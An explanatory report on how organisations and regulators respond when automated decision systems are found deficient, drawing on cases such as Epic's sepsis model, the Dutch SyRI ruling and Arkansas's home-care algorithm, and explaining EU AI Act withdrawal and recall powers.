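# What happens when an AI system is found deficient: suspension, decommissioning and public trust

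## What counts as finding an AI system deficient, and why do the consequences matter?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or gives a score or recommendation to someone who does. Tax offices, benefit agencies, police forces, hospitals, schools and banks use such systems. Some apply rules that officials wrote, and others apply a model that has learned patterns from past cases. Auditors, courts and reporters have found serious faults in many of them. Some of the organisations in charge corrected the software and kept using it, some switched it off, and some did nothing. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted gone. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them by the time of writing and were still using the other 16. The sample was limited to cases with plenty of public documentation, so the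 ratio doesn't show how often faulty systems survive in general.

The operator of an AI system is the organisation that uses it, as distinct from the vendor or developer that built it. A finding of deficiency is a conclusion by an auditor, regulator, court, inquiry or internal review that the system is unlawful, inaccurate, discriminatory, unsafe or unproven for its use. The operator can then repair the system, which means keeping it but changing it or the rules for its use. It can also suspend the system, which is meant to be temporary, or decommission it, which means ending its use permanently and dealing with the data, records and contracts left behind. The fallback process is how decisions are made once the system is off, usually by staff or an older method. Redress is separate from these steps and means correcting past decisions and compensating the people they harmed.

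### From a score to a decision

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. Software compares her application with earlier ones and recommends refusal. An officer sees the recommendation beside her file, agrees with it and signs the refusal letter. Officially the officer made the decision, but the software may have determined it.

Canada's federal rules treat this as automated decision-making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement, from fixed rules to generative AI, including one that only shows a score to the officer who decides. Software that applies a plain legal test, such as a minimum age of 18, is not covered. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, also define these systems by whether they help or replace human decision-making.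 It makes little difference to the woman with the refusal letter whether a neural network or a simple formula got her case wrong. A wide definition also avoids an argument about what counts as AI, which lawyers have not settled. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, explore where classical statistics ends and AI begins under the EU's AI Act.

How much weight the score carries makes a large difference, though, and the leading European ruling on this is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German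 court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, the scoring company would owe the applicant no explanation because it did not decide, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

### Who makes the finding

The bodies that investigate these systems differ in their access to the code, data, documents and staff, and in their power to compel a response.

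| Investigator | Access to the system | Power to compel a response |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Potentially complete | Whatever management allows |
| State auditor | Official records, if agencies hand them over | Usually recommendations, which parliament can back |
| Inspectorate | Documents, data and staff interviews | Varies; often recommendations |
| Data protection authority | Information about the processing of personal data | Legally binding decisions, open to appeal |
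| Court | What the parties put before it | Binding judgment |
| Public inquiry | Testimony and documents, mostly after the harm | Can summon witnesses, then reports |
| Journalists and researchers | Outputs, leaks and public records | None, apart from publicity |

Auditors inside an agency can see the most, but *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cautions that they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team under review. The paper therefore also looks to outside auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the GAO can have trouble getting access. It spent 18 months examining how agencies had protected data from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that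 four agencies gave the GAO incomplete information and two did not engage. Two agencies disputed its authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The GAO could not establish how far DOGE's access had reached or whether the team had followed security rules. The audit concerned data security, not AI, but an agency could withhold records about an algorithm just as easily.

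Courts tend to lack the information they need to assess an AI system. In a case about SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked official files to detect benefit and tax fraud, the State described the software as a simple comparison of existing data. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check this description, because the State had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens might adjust their behaviour. The court could still rule on the legislation, which was public, but a court that must decide whether a model is accurate needs information about the model itself.

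Journalists and academics often have to study AI systems from the outside. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) traces one method to studies of housing discrimination, which send out pairs of testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, and compare how a landlord treats them. Researchers can test an algorithm the same way, with real or simulated users. This can expose a pattern of unequal treatment, but often not its cause. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) notes that outputs alone often provide too little evidence when undocumented workflows and data pipelines shape what a system does. *Access Denied* (2025) describes how companies also resist audits through lobbying against auditors' access, appeals to intellectual property and legal retaliation.

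Publicity can still matter. Redden and colleagues found 31 government systems that had been halted after entering use, 17 of which had drawn investigative or critical media coverage. Lawsuits and official reviews often accompanied the coverage, so the count doesn't show what the press achieved by itself.

### Five kinds of deficiency

A system is unlawful if it lacks a valid legal basis or its operator breaks the rules for using it. For example, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the law governing SyRI violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life.

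An inaccurate system gets its predictions or calculations wrong. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found software errors of this kind in OxRec, which probation staff use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A discriminatory system puts some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. It can do this without data on ethnicity, because a person's neighbourhood or income can serve as a proxy. A model that predicts well on average can still discriminate if its errors are concentrated in one group.

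Operators also use sound tools in settings they don't suit. A model is trained on data from a particular group and period, and its error rate may change when it is applied to others. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that the Dutch probation service's risk tools were based on outdated data from a different setting and target group.

A system that nobody has shown to work is a different case, because it might work well. The same inspectors found no software errors in STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, two tools that many countries use to assess male sex offenders. But nobody had validated either tool on a Dutch population, so the probation service could not tell whether they worked there. Poor records leave an auditor with a similar doubt, because an outsider cannot easily tell undocumented testing from no testing. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog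 finds* reports that an inspector general found no testing documents for four of five AI uses at the US tax agency, the IRS, although managers maintained that they had carried out data checks.

Whether an AI system can be repaired depends largely on the kind of deficiency. Programmers can correct a formula or retrain a model on recent local data, then measure whether the errors have fallen. These fixes cannot supply a missing legal basis. EU data protection law, as the CJEU reads it, prohibits a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even a credit score that was always right would be unlawful without one of these. The operator can ask the legislature for a new law or rearrange the work so that the score no longer determines the outcome. With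 SyRI, the fault lay in the legislation, which the people who ran the software could not change.

There are exceptions in both directions. Some legal faults amount to missing paperwork. The Dutch probation service had never carried out the data protection impact assessments that the law required, but it could start drawing them up. Some inaccuracy can't be fixed by engineering, because the available data contain too little information about what the operator wants to predict. Other objections can't be answered by any repair. Johnson and colleagues point to critics of predictive policing who doubt that such systems should exist at all. They also describe an algorithm in Arkansas that cut the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nobody in the state could explain one recipient's cut, and that person asked for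 the algorithm to be turned off and human assessment to be restored, which took three years and a state court ruling.

### Accountability, with and without consequences

A finding can be correct and public but have no effect. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) observes that the regime established procedural compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms. The paper also cites a study of Canada's federal AI register, which found that the register gives the public visibility but no way to contest anything. An incomplete audit may even do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses research in which New York audits could meet the legal requirements while assessing bias incompletely, and warns of "audit washing", where an audit lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it.

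Whether any of this amounts to accountability depends on how the word is defined. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. For Bovens, publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public in advance is not enough either, because accountability concerns past conduct.

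For an automated system, the actor has to be the operator or the developer, since nobody can fine or dismiss a program. Kun sometimes writes as though the AI itself must answer, but his fuller definition, in which the forum questions a responsible party about the AI, is the workable one.

Scholars disagree about the last element, the possible consequences. Suppose an audit office finds a benefits agency's fraud model inaccurate, and the agency answers every question, publishes the report in full and goes on using the model unchanged. Scholars who think reporting, justification and debate are enough would say the agency has been held to account. According to Kun, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg counts only one type of sanction as part of accountability, a penalty for failing to answer or for answering inadequately, and this agency has answered. Bovens would consider the agency accountable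 if somebody could have imposed consequences, even if they chose not to, for example if parliament could have forced the minister out. Otherwise, the agency had only supplied information. Kun also requires that the forum be able to impose sanctions, and he adds a stage in which the system itself changes, because he sees better future conduct as the purpose of accountability.

Bovens's test is practical because one can apply it by asking who could have imposed what consequences. It is weaker where a power exists on paper but nobody ever uses it, because after enough years an agency facing such a power will probably behave much like one facing none.

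Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because he did not want to exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can be very effective at securing redress. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence. The consequence does not have to come from the forum itself. An audit office that exposes mismanagement usually cannot enforce its advice, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency. A finding against an algorithm often has to pass through this chain, and it can stall at any point.

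### Trust and trustworthiness

Organisations often justify audits, and the decisions that follow them, as ways to restore public trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should instead be for people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. Trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution or a system, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. People can misjudge trustworthiness in either direction. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. Trust benefits the people who place it only when its object deserves it. By this standard, a shutdown makes matters worse if it reassures the public about an agency that is still running other faulty systems.

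Opinion polls cannot settle who deserves trust. O'Neill cites a 2007 British survey in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These attitudes to whole professions are of little use to someone deciding whether to believe one doctor about one treatment. That person needs evidence that the doctor is honest, competent and reliable in that matter.

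According to O'Neill, audits can give institutions a reason to behave well, because poor results have consequences for them, and can give non-experts evidence on which to judge those institutions. Many accountability systems do only the first, producing reports that outsiders cannot use. O'Neill thinks this may partly explain why polls generally recorded falling trust during decades when accountability requirements grew. The evidence for this is that the two trends coincided, and she notes that there had been little research on the link. Her practical point, that people can judge an operator only on evidence they can understand, does not depend on this explanation. An agency that switches off a faulty system without explaining what went wrong, or how it will make the same decisions from now on, gives people very little of that evidence.

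## What can be done with a deficient system, and how is it shut down safely?

Operators have options between keeping a faulty system and switching it off. The table lists six responses in order of severity. Operators can also combine them, for instance by letting a model keep approving applications while staff take over the refusals.

| Response | What stops | What continues | What would allow normal use again |
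|---|---|---|---|
| Use with conditions | Unchecked reliance on the output | The same system, with added checks | Evidence that the fault is gone or harmless |
| Repair | The faulty version, once a new one is ready | Often the old version, while the work goes on | Tests of the new version on local cases |
| Narrower use | Use for the groups or decisions that the fault affects | Use for everything else | Separate evidence for each excluded group or decision |
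| Suspension | All use, for now | Decisions, through the fallback process | Meeting stated conditions, such as a passed validation or a new law |
| Decommissioning | All use, for good | Record-keeping, appeals and redress | Nothing, short of approving a new system |
| Deletion of the model | Any possibility of running it | The effects of its past decisions | Nothing, short of building it again |

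Keeping a deficient system in use under conditions costs the least, but the conditions usually depend on a person checking the output. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) draws on research from the 1990s in which people trusted machine outputs too much, even when the outputs were wrong. An operator that relies on such a check should at least count how often staff overrule the system when it is wrong.

A suspension needs restart conditions from the beginning, or it can drag on without a decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests ways to apply its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in the *AI RMF Playbook*. It advises organisations to set criteria for returning an updated component to service, and to decommission and preserve any component that cannot meet them.

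Deleting a deficient system can destroy evidence that investigators and victims need. For this reason, NIST warns against deleting models indiscriminately and suggests storing retired ones for a set period. Deletion makes more sense when the operator had no right to hold the model or its training data. Even then, someone must first decide whether a court or regulator needs a copy.

### The case for repair, and Epic's sepsis model

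Repairing a deficient system keeps a useful tool in service, and the fallback process may be worse than the faulty software. Staff make mistakes too, often inconsistent ones that nobody measures. A programmer can correct a formula once for all later cases, while retraining several hundred officials takes months and may not work.

Epic's sepsis prediction model is a good test of this argument. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, a medical-records software company, built the model to calculate a sepsis risk score from a patient's record. It can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's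 health system.

Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

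Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It correctly flagged 843 stays, about one in eight of its alerts. In only 183 of those 843 stays had the patient not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each such patient. The 183 is an upper limit on how many patients the alerts could have helped, because an alert can come too late or a busy doctor can ignore it.

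The two sets of figures differed partly because of a disagreement about what the model should predict. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A developer can repair this kind of fault. According to the health news outlet STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

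These changes address real weaknesses. A model that takes antibiotic orders as a signal can learn to detect sepsis that doctors already suspect. A later study of 77,582 patients measured an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and a lower one for predictions made before the first sign of treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. Local training matters because results differ between hospitals, and the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

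It is harder to tell whether the repair worked. A review by Northwell Health researchers, reported by TechTarget, pooled outside tests of the sepsis model published up to August 2025 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. That average doesn't show how much the second version improved on the first, which would require comparing both versions on the same patients, ideally in many hospitals. A repair also takes effect only in hospitals that install it, and two county emergency departments were still using version 1 throughout 2023.

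A hospital with the Michigan results could reasonably have kept the model or turned it off. Doctors and nurses look for sepsis with or without an alert, so a fallback was already in place. Without the model, staff would have lost at most 183 useful warnings and avoided thousands of useless ones. A benefits office that has let its caseworkers go does not have the same choice, because it has no caseworkers to take over if the system is turned off.

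### The case for stopping

Repair cannot correct a faulty purpose or legal basis. It also takes time, and if the old version keeps running in the meantime, people go on being harmed by a fault the operator knows about. Nobody can be sure beforehand that a repair will succeed, but an operator under criticism has an interest in promising one anyway.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) treats stopping an AI system as a normal part of running it. Under Manage 1.1, organisations should determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its use should proceed. Under Manage 2.1, they should consider viable alternatives that do not use AI. Under Manage 2.4, somebody must have the responsibility and the means to bypass or switch off a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Under Govern 1.7, organisations should have procedures for decommissioning systems without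 increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy.

The Playbook also describes when deactivation may be necessary: at the end of a system's planned life, when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, when fixes are beyond its capacity, when fixes would still fall short of legal or other standards, or when nobody can fix an impending risk in time. These are sensible grounds, but the organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so one with a high tolerance can follow the framework and never switch anything off. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

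### Weighing errors against delays: an invented example

In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 benefit applications a week, and its automated system wrongly refuses 6% of them. Staff would wrongly refuse 4%, but they can handle only 700 applications a week. The office is considering halting the system for ten weeks while programmers repair it.

Over ten weeks, 10,000 people apply. The system would wrongly refuse 600 of them. If staff eventually decide every case, they will wrongly refuse 400, so the halt prevents 200 wrongful refusals. But staff decide only 7,000 applications in the ten weeks, which leaves 3,000 people waiting. The office therefore delays 15 decisions for each wrongful refusal it prevents. Halting is better if one wrongful refusal is worse than 15 delays.

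In general, suppose that N people apply each week, staff can decide C cases, the system's rate of wrongful refusal is s and the staff's is h. As long as staff cannot keep up but make fewer errors than the system, the number of delays for each refusal prevented is:

(N − C) ÷ (N × (s − h))

With the figures above, this is 300 ÷ (1,000 × 0.02), or 15. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Wrongful refusals prevented | Decisions delayed | Delays per refusal prevented |
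|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3,000 | 15 |
| The system wrongly refuses 10% | 600 | 3,000 | 5 |
| Staff wrongly refuse 5%, because they are rushed | 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Staff wrongly refuse 7% | None; 100 more occur | 3,000 | Halting is worse on both counts |
| Staff can handle 900 a week | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Staff can handle 400 a week | 200 | 6,000 | 30 |
| Staff can handle 1,000 a week | 200 | 0 | 0; halting is better |

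A one-point rise in staff errors doubles the losses from the halt, so an office that halts the system and then pushes its staff to work faster may miss much of the benefit it hoped for. Hiring enough staff to make 200 more decisions a week cuts the number of delays by two-thirds.

The length of the halt does not appear in the formula, because a longer halt prevents more refusals and delays more decisions in the same proportion. But a longer halt also makes each delay longer. Suppose staff set aside 300 applications a week for ten weeks, then work through them while the repaired system handles new ones. The applicants whose cases were set aside wait about seven weeks on average, or about fourteen if the halt lasts twenty weeks. It may be reasonable to make fifteen people wait seven weeks to spare one person a wrongful refusal, but perhaps not to make them wait fourteen, particularly if they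 have no other income.

Narrower use might be better than both options. If the system refuses fewer than 700 applications a week, staff could decide those cases themselves and let the system's approvals stand, without creating a backlog. This works only if staff judge each case afresh instead of following the software. It also would not catch wrongful approvals, which the example leaves out.

A real office would seldom know its error rates this precisely, and it probably knows least about its staff's error rate. It could get a rough estimate of both the system's rate and the staff's by having experienced people decide a sample of a few hundred old cases again, without seeing the original results.

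### Shutting the system down

An operator that decides to stop a system needs to find out what else depends on it. A fraud score may feed a work queue, a monthly report and another agency's database. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) shows how often people neglect this. It followed public software projects that relied on commercial AI models whose providers had announced shutdown dates. Programmers made an estimated 82% of the changes away from a retired model after its shutdown date. Not all of these projects had broken, since the programmers described 45% of the late changes as planned work and mentioned no failure.

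Some failures were silent, which is more dangerous than a crash. In about 8% of the genuine changes, the software had hidden the fault, for example by returning an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A benefits system that fails this way could give every applicant the same risk score, and staff might not notice for weeks.

Longer notice seems to help. Kim found that 13% of the changes came late after a year's notice for one OpenAI service, compared with 86 to 98% for three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. However, the OpenAI change required more rewriting, which may have led programmers to plan ahead. An agency stopping a harmful system can rarely wait a year, so it needs a list of dependencies before anything goes wrong.

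The fallback process has to start before the system stops, or at the same moment. Staff may have left or lost the skill of deciding cases unaided. Frimpong calls this "capability debris", one of six kinds of damage that can outlast a system. An operator can check for this by having staff decide a batch of cases without the system's score. If the system is doing serious harm and the fallback is not ready, the operator can at least hold back adverse decisions, such as cuts and refusals, until a person has looked at them.

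Before anyone dismantles the system, the operator needs to copy the exact model version, the thresholds, the input data, the logs and the scores as evidence. NIST advises preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. Its guidance on decommissioning mentions usernames and passwords, since a stored model that nobody can open is of little use. Without these records, a person who was refused a benefit may never find out why.

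The people affected by a shutdown need to be told about it. Under *Statement 40* of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, agencies must tell employees, partners and users when it will happen, why, and what effects to expect. People whom a system has scored often never used it themselves, so an agency that reads this list narrowly could fail to inform them. NIST's framework names affected communities. A useful letter would tell a person whether the system played a part in their case, who will decide it now and how to ask for a review. People may also become emotionally attached to systems they talk to. Under NIST's guidance on generative AI, organisations should consider this attachment too, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

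The operator then has to end the vendor's contract without losing access to records that only the vendor holds, and settle who returns or erases personal data. The Australian Government's *Statement 41* requires agencies to keep compliance records, and also to wipe servers and leave no data in cloud services. These duties conflict if a technician wipes the data before saving the records.

Finally, somebody has to confirm that the system is off. An overnight job may still call the model after staff logins are cancelled. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the Australian Government's *Decommission* addendum has agencies shut down each agent individually. Old scores also remain in case files, where the next official may treat them as facts, and they may be used as facts in training the next model. Frimpong illustrates the risk with Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which had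 learned to mark down women's CVs. A reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. He acknowledges that nobody has documented how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so its lasting influence there is an inference. An operator can search its own files for the old scores and mark them as unreliable.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas had to stop its home-care algorithm with almost none of this in place. Its ARChoices programme pays for aides who help disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. That January, the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurse's judgement with a formula called RUGs (Resource Utilization Groups). A nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with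 a fixed number of hours. *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented many recipients for free, says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

The new formula cut the hours of care for 47% of participants. One of them, Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. A federal judge restored her hours until the department explained the specific reasons for the cut in writing (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts*, 2016). The order did not stop the use of the formula, and seven other recipients, who had lost 43% of their care on average, then sued in state court. In *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017), Legal Aid described people sitting in their own waste and going without meals.

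Arkansas officials defended the formula, saying that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, that the assessment was more objective and that many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had produced neither evidence of bias nor data on the changes. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design the system, also defended formulas as a way to share out limited care. But in University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he recommended protecting existing recipients or adjusting their care gradually, and leaving people some room to change the result. Arkansas had ignored this advice. The lawsuit also revealed that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, errors that reduced the hours of hundreds of people, The Markup (2020) reported.

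On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula because he found that the department had not given adequate public notice before applying it to about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). The state could therefore resume using the formula by adopting the rules properly, whether or not the complaints about it were justified.

The department tried to do so within days, through an emergency rule that a panel of legislators approved. Griffen suspended the rule and found the department in contempt of court. Officials now had no method they considered lawful. Legal Aid wanted them to return to nurses' judgement, but in June a federal Medicaid official wrote that the state could not, because the federal government had approved only the formula. Legal Aid's lawyer Kevin De Liban called the state's enquiry slanted and pointed out that nurses had used discretion before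 2016. By then 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 existing participants were due for reassessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

The queues grew all summer. At the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees had no care hours and 2,411 existing ones were overdue for reassessment, the newspaper reported in *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The department held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and on 8 October Griffen allowed the formula again. The state court ruling that Johnson and colleagues mention had therefore only suspended the formula, for about five months. The formula then ran until January 2019, when a different method replaced it. In April, the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

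The replacement, a simpler system that still used algorithms, harmed people in a new way by finding 30% of participants ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the recipients' side of the litigation. In 2019 three people sued state officials over the new system. The department had removed one of them from the programme and cut the other two's care by roughly 30%, although their health had not improved. All three had appealed at once and asked to keep their care in the meantime, as the law allowed, but the department cut it anyway. Legal Aid had warned the department about this failure at least 18 times since 2016. In December 2022 a federal appeals court let the case against the officials go ahead, according to Midpage's summary, *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022).

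The state settled in 2023 for $460,000. Each of the three received $120,000, and the remaining $100,000 covered Legal Aid's expenses (Albarado, 2023, *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*). The department, whose programme by then served roughly 11,000 people, also agreed to correct its appeal procedures, retrain staff and report regularly to Legal Aid (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023, *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements in lawsuit*). The payments to the three were for care they had lost under the replacement system, and the settlement did not compensate the thousands whose hours the original formula had cut.

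## Who can order an AI system to be stopped?

An operator can switch off its own system at any time, and Johnson and colleagues found that most of the abandoned systems in their sample ended that way. If the operator refuses, someone else needs the legal power to stop the system. Legislatures can ban a type of system, and governments can set rules for their own agencies, as the US did for federal AI that fails minimum requirements. Otherwise the power lies with regulators and courts, and it depends on the kind of wrong they deal with. A product safety authority has to establish different things from a court that protects a constitutional right.

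### Stopping a product under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate toys or lifts. Each country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. They can demand a system's documentation, data sets and source code, and anyone can complain to them, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can order a withdrawal, which stops a system being supplied to anyone new, or a recall, which takes back or disables copies that customers already have. The Act's term "operator" covers vendors, importers, distributors and the organisations that use a system.

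Suppose that in 2029 a job applicant in Latvia complains that CV-ranking software, first sold the year before, seems to mark down people over 50. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, the authority must act if it has sufficient reason to think that the software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and age discrimination would qualify. It must evaluate whether the software meets all the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. Because the case concerns fundamental rights, it must also work with the national body that protects them. The vendor has to cooperate. The article sets no deadline for the evaluation, which could take months.

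If the authority finds a breach, it must, without undue delay, order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the software. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter limit. The vendor must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, not only in Latvia.

Three weeks is long enough to change a threshold or switch something off, but not to collect new data, retrain a model and validate it. Epic's overhaul of its sepsis model, for example, came the year after the Michigan study. A vendor whose software had a serious fault would probably have to withdraw or disable it first and repair it afterwards.

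If the vendor does not do enough in time, the authority must provisionally ban or restrict the software in Latvia, withdraw it or recall it. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, describing the fault, the risk and the vendor's arguments. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must restrict the software in their own markets. If anyone objects, the Commission decides under Article 81. A Latvian decision could therefore take a product off sale in all 27 member states, although a vendor that resists might go on selling it in the other 26 for several months.

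A system can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous, for instance because a vendor tested it properly on one population and it works badly on another. The European Commission's text of *Article 82* covers such high-risk systems. ("High-risk" is the Act's category for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing.) After evaluating the system and consulting the body that protects fundamental rights, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk, so compliance alone is not a defence for the vendor. The authority sets the deadline, with no 15-day limit. The Commission reviews every such measure and decides whether it is justified, even if no country has objected.

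An authority can also stop a system over missing paperwork. The European Commission's text of *Article 83* lists formal faults in high-risk systems, including a missing CE marking (the maker's mark that a product meets EU rules), a missing entry in the EU database and unavailable technical documentation. The authority gives the provider time to correct the fault. If the fault persists, the authority must take proportionate steps to restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Formal faults are the easiest to prove, because nobody has to show that the system harmed anyone. But the provider can end the matter by producing the missing documents, even if the model is still biased.

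Powers to order withdrawal or recall suit software that one company sells to another. A benefits agency that wrote its own fraud model has no supplier to return it to, so an order to correct the model would probably matter more there.

### What EU authorities can enforce before December 2027

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties that such orders would enforce. It moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change Articles 79, 82 and 83. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, which covers the enforcement chapter. Authorities have therefore had the power to stop AI systems since August 2026, but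 most of the rules that a faulty hiring or benefits system might break do not apply yet.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance authorities' powers; transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
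| 2 December 2027 | Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Obligations for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, an authority can mainly act against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the prohibited practices include emotion recognition at work and in schools, with limited exceptions, and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. People can also complain about the newly banned sexual images or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

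An authority can do much less about a hiring tool that is merely inaccurate or biased. An evaluation under Article 79 checks whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, but the requirements on accuracy and data quality do not apply yet. Article 82 covers systems that are risky despite complying with the Act, but only if they are classified as high-risk, and the amendment also postponed the rules for that classification. Article 83 has the same limit. An authority could argue for a broader reading, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

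The Act will apply to operators of a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged product, because the test is whether the same type and model was on sale before that date. The exemption has no end date, except that public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's outright bans apply to both old and new systems.

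A drawback of the transitional rule is that it can discourage operators from fixing old systems. A bank with a flawed credit model from early 2027 could leave it alone and stay outside the high-risk rules, while a thorough repair in 2028 might count as a significant change and bring the model under all of them. Legal 500 warns companies considering an early launch about this effect.

Many countries were also slow to appoint the authorities, which were due by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. Three of the eight still awaited a final national decision in the April list. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, counted nine countries that had designated both of the authorities the Act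 requires by 17 June. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, expected the process to continue for months or years.

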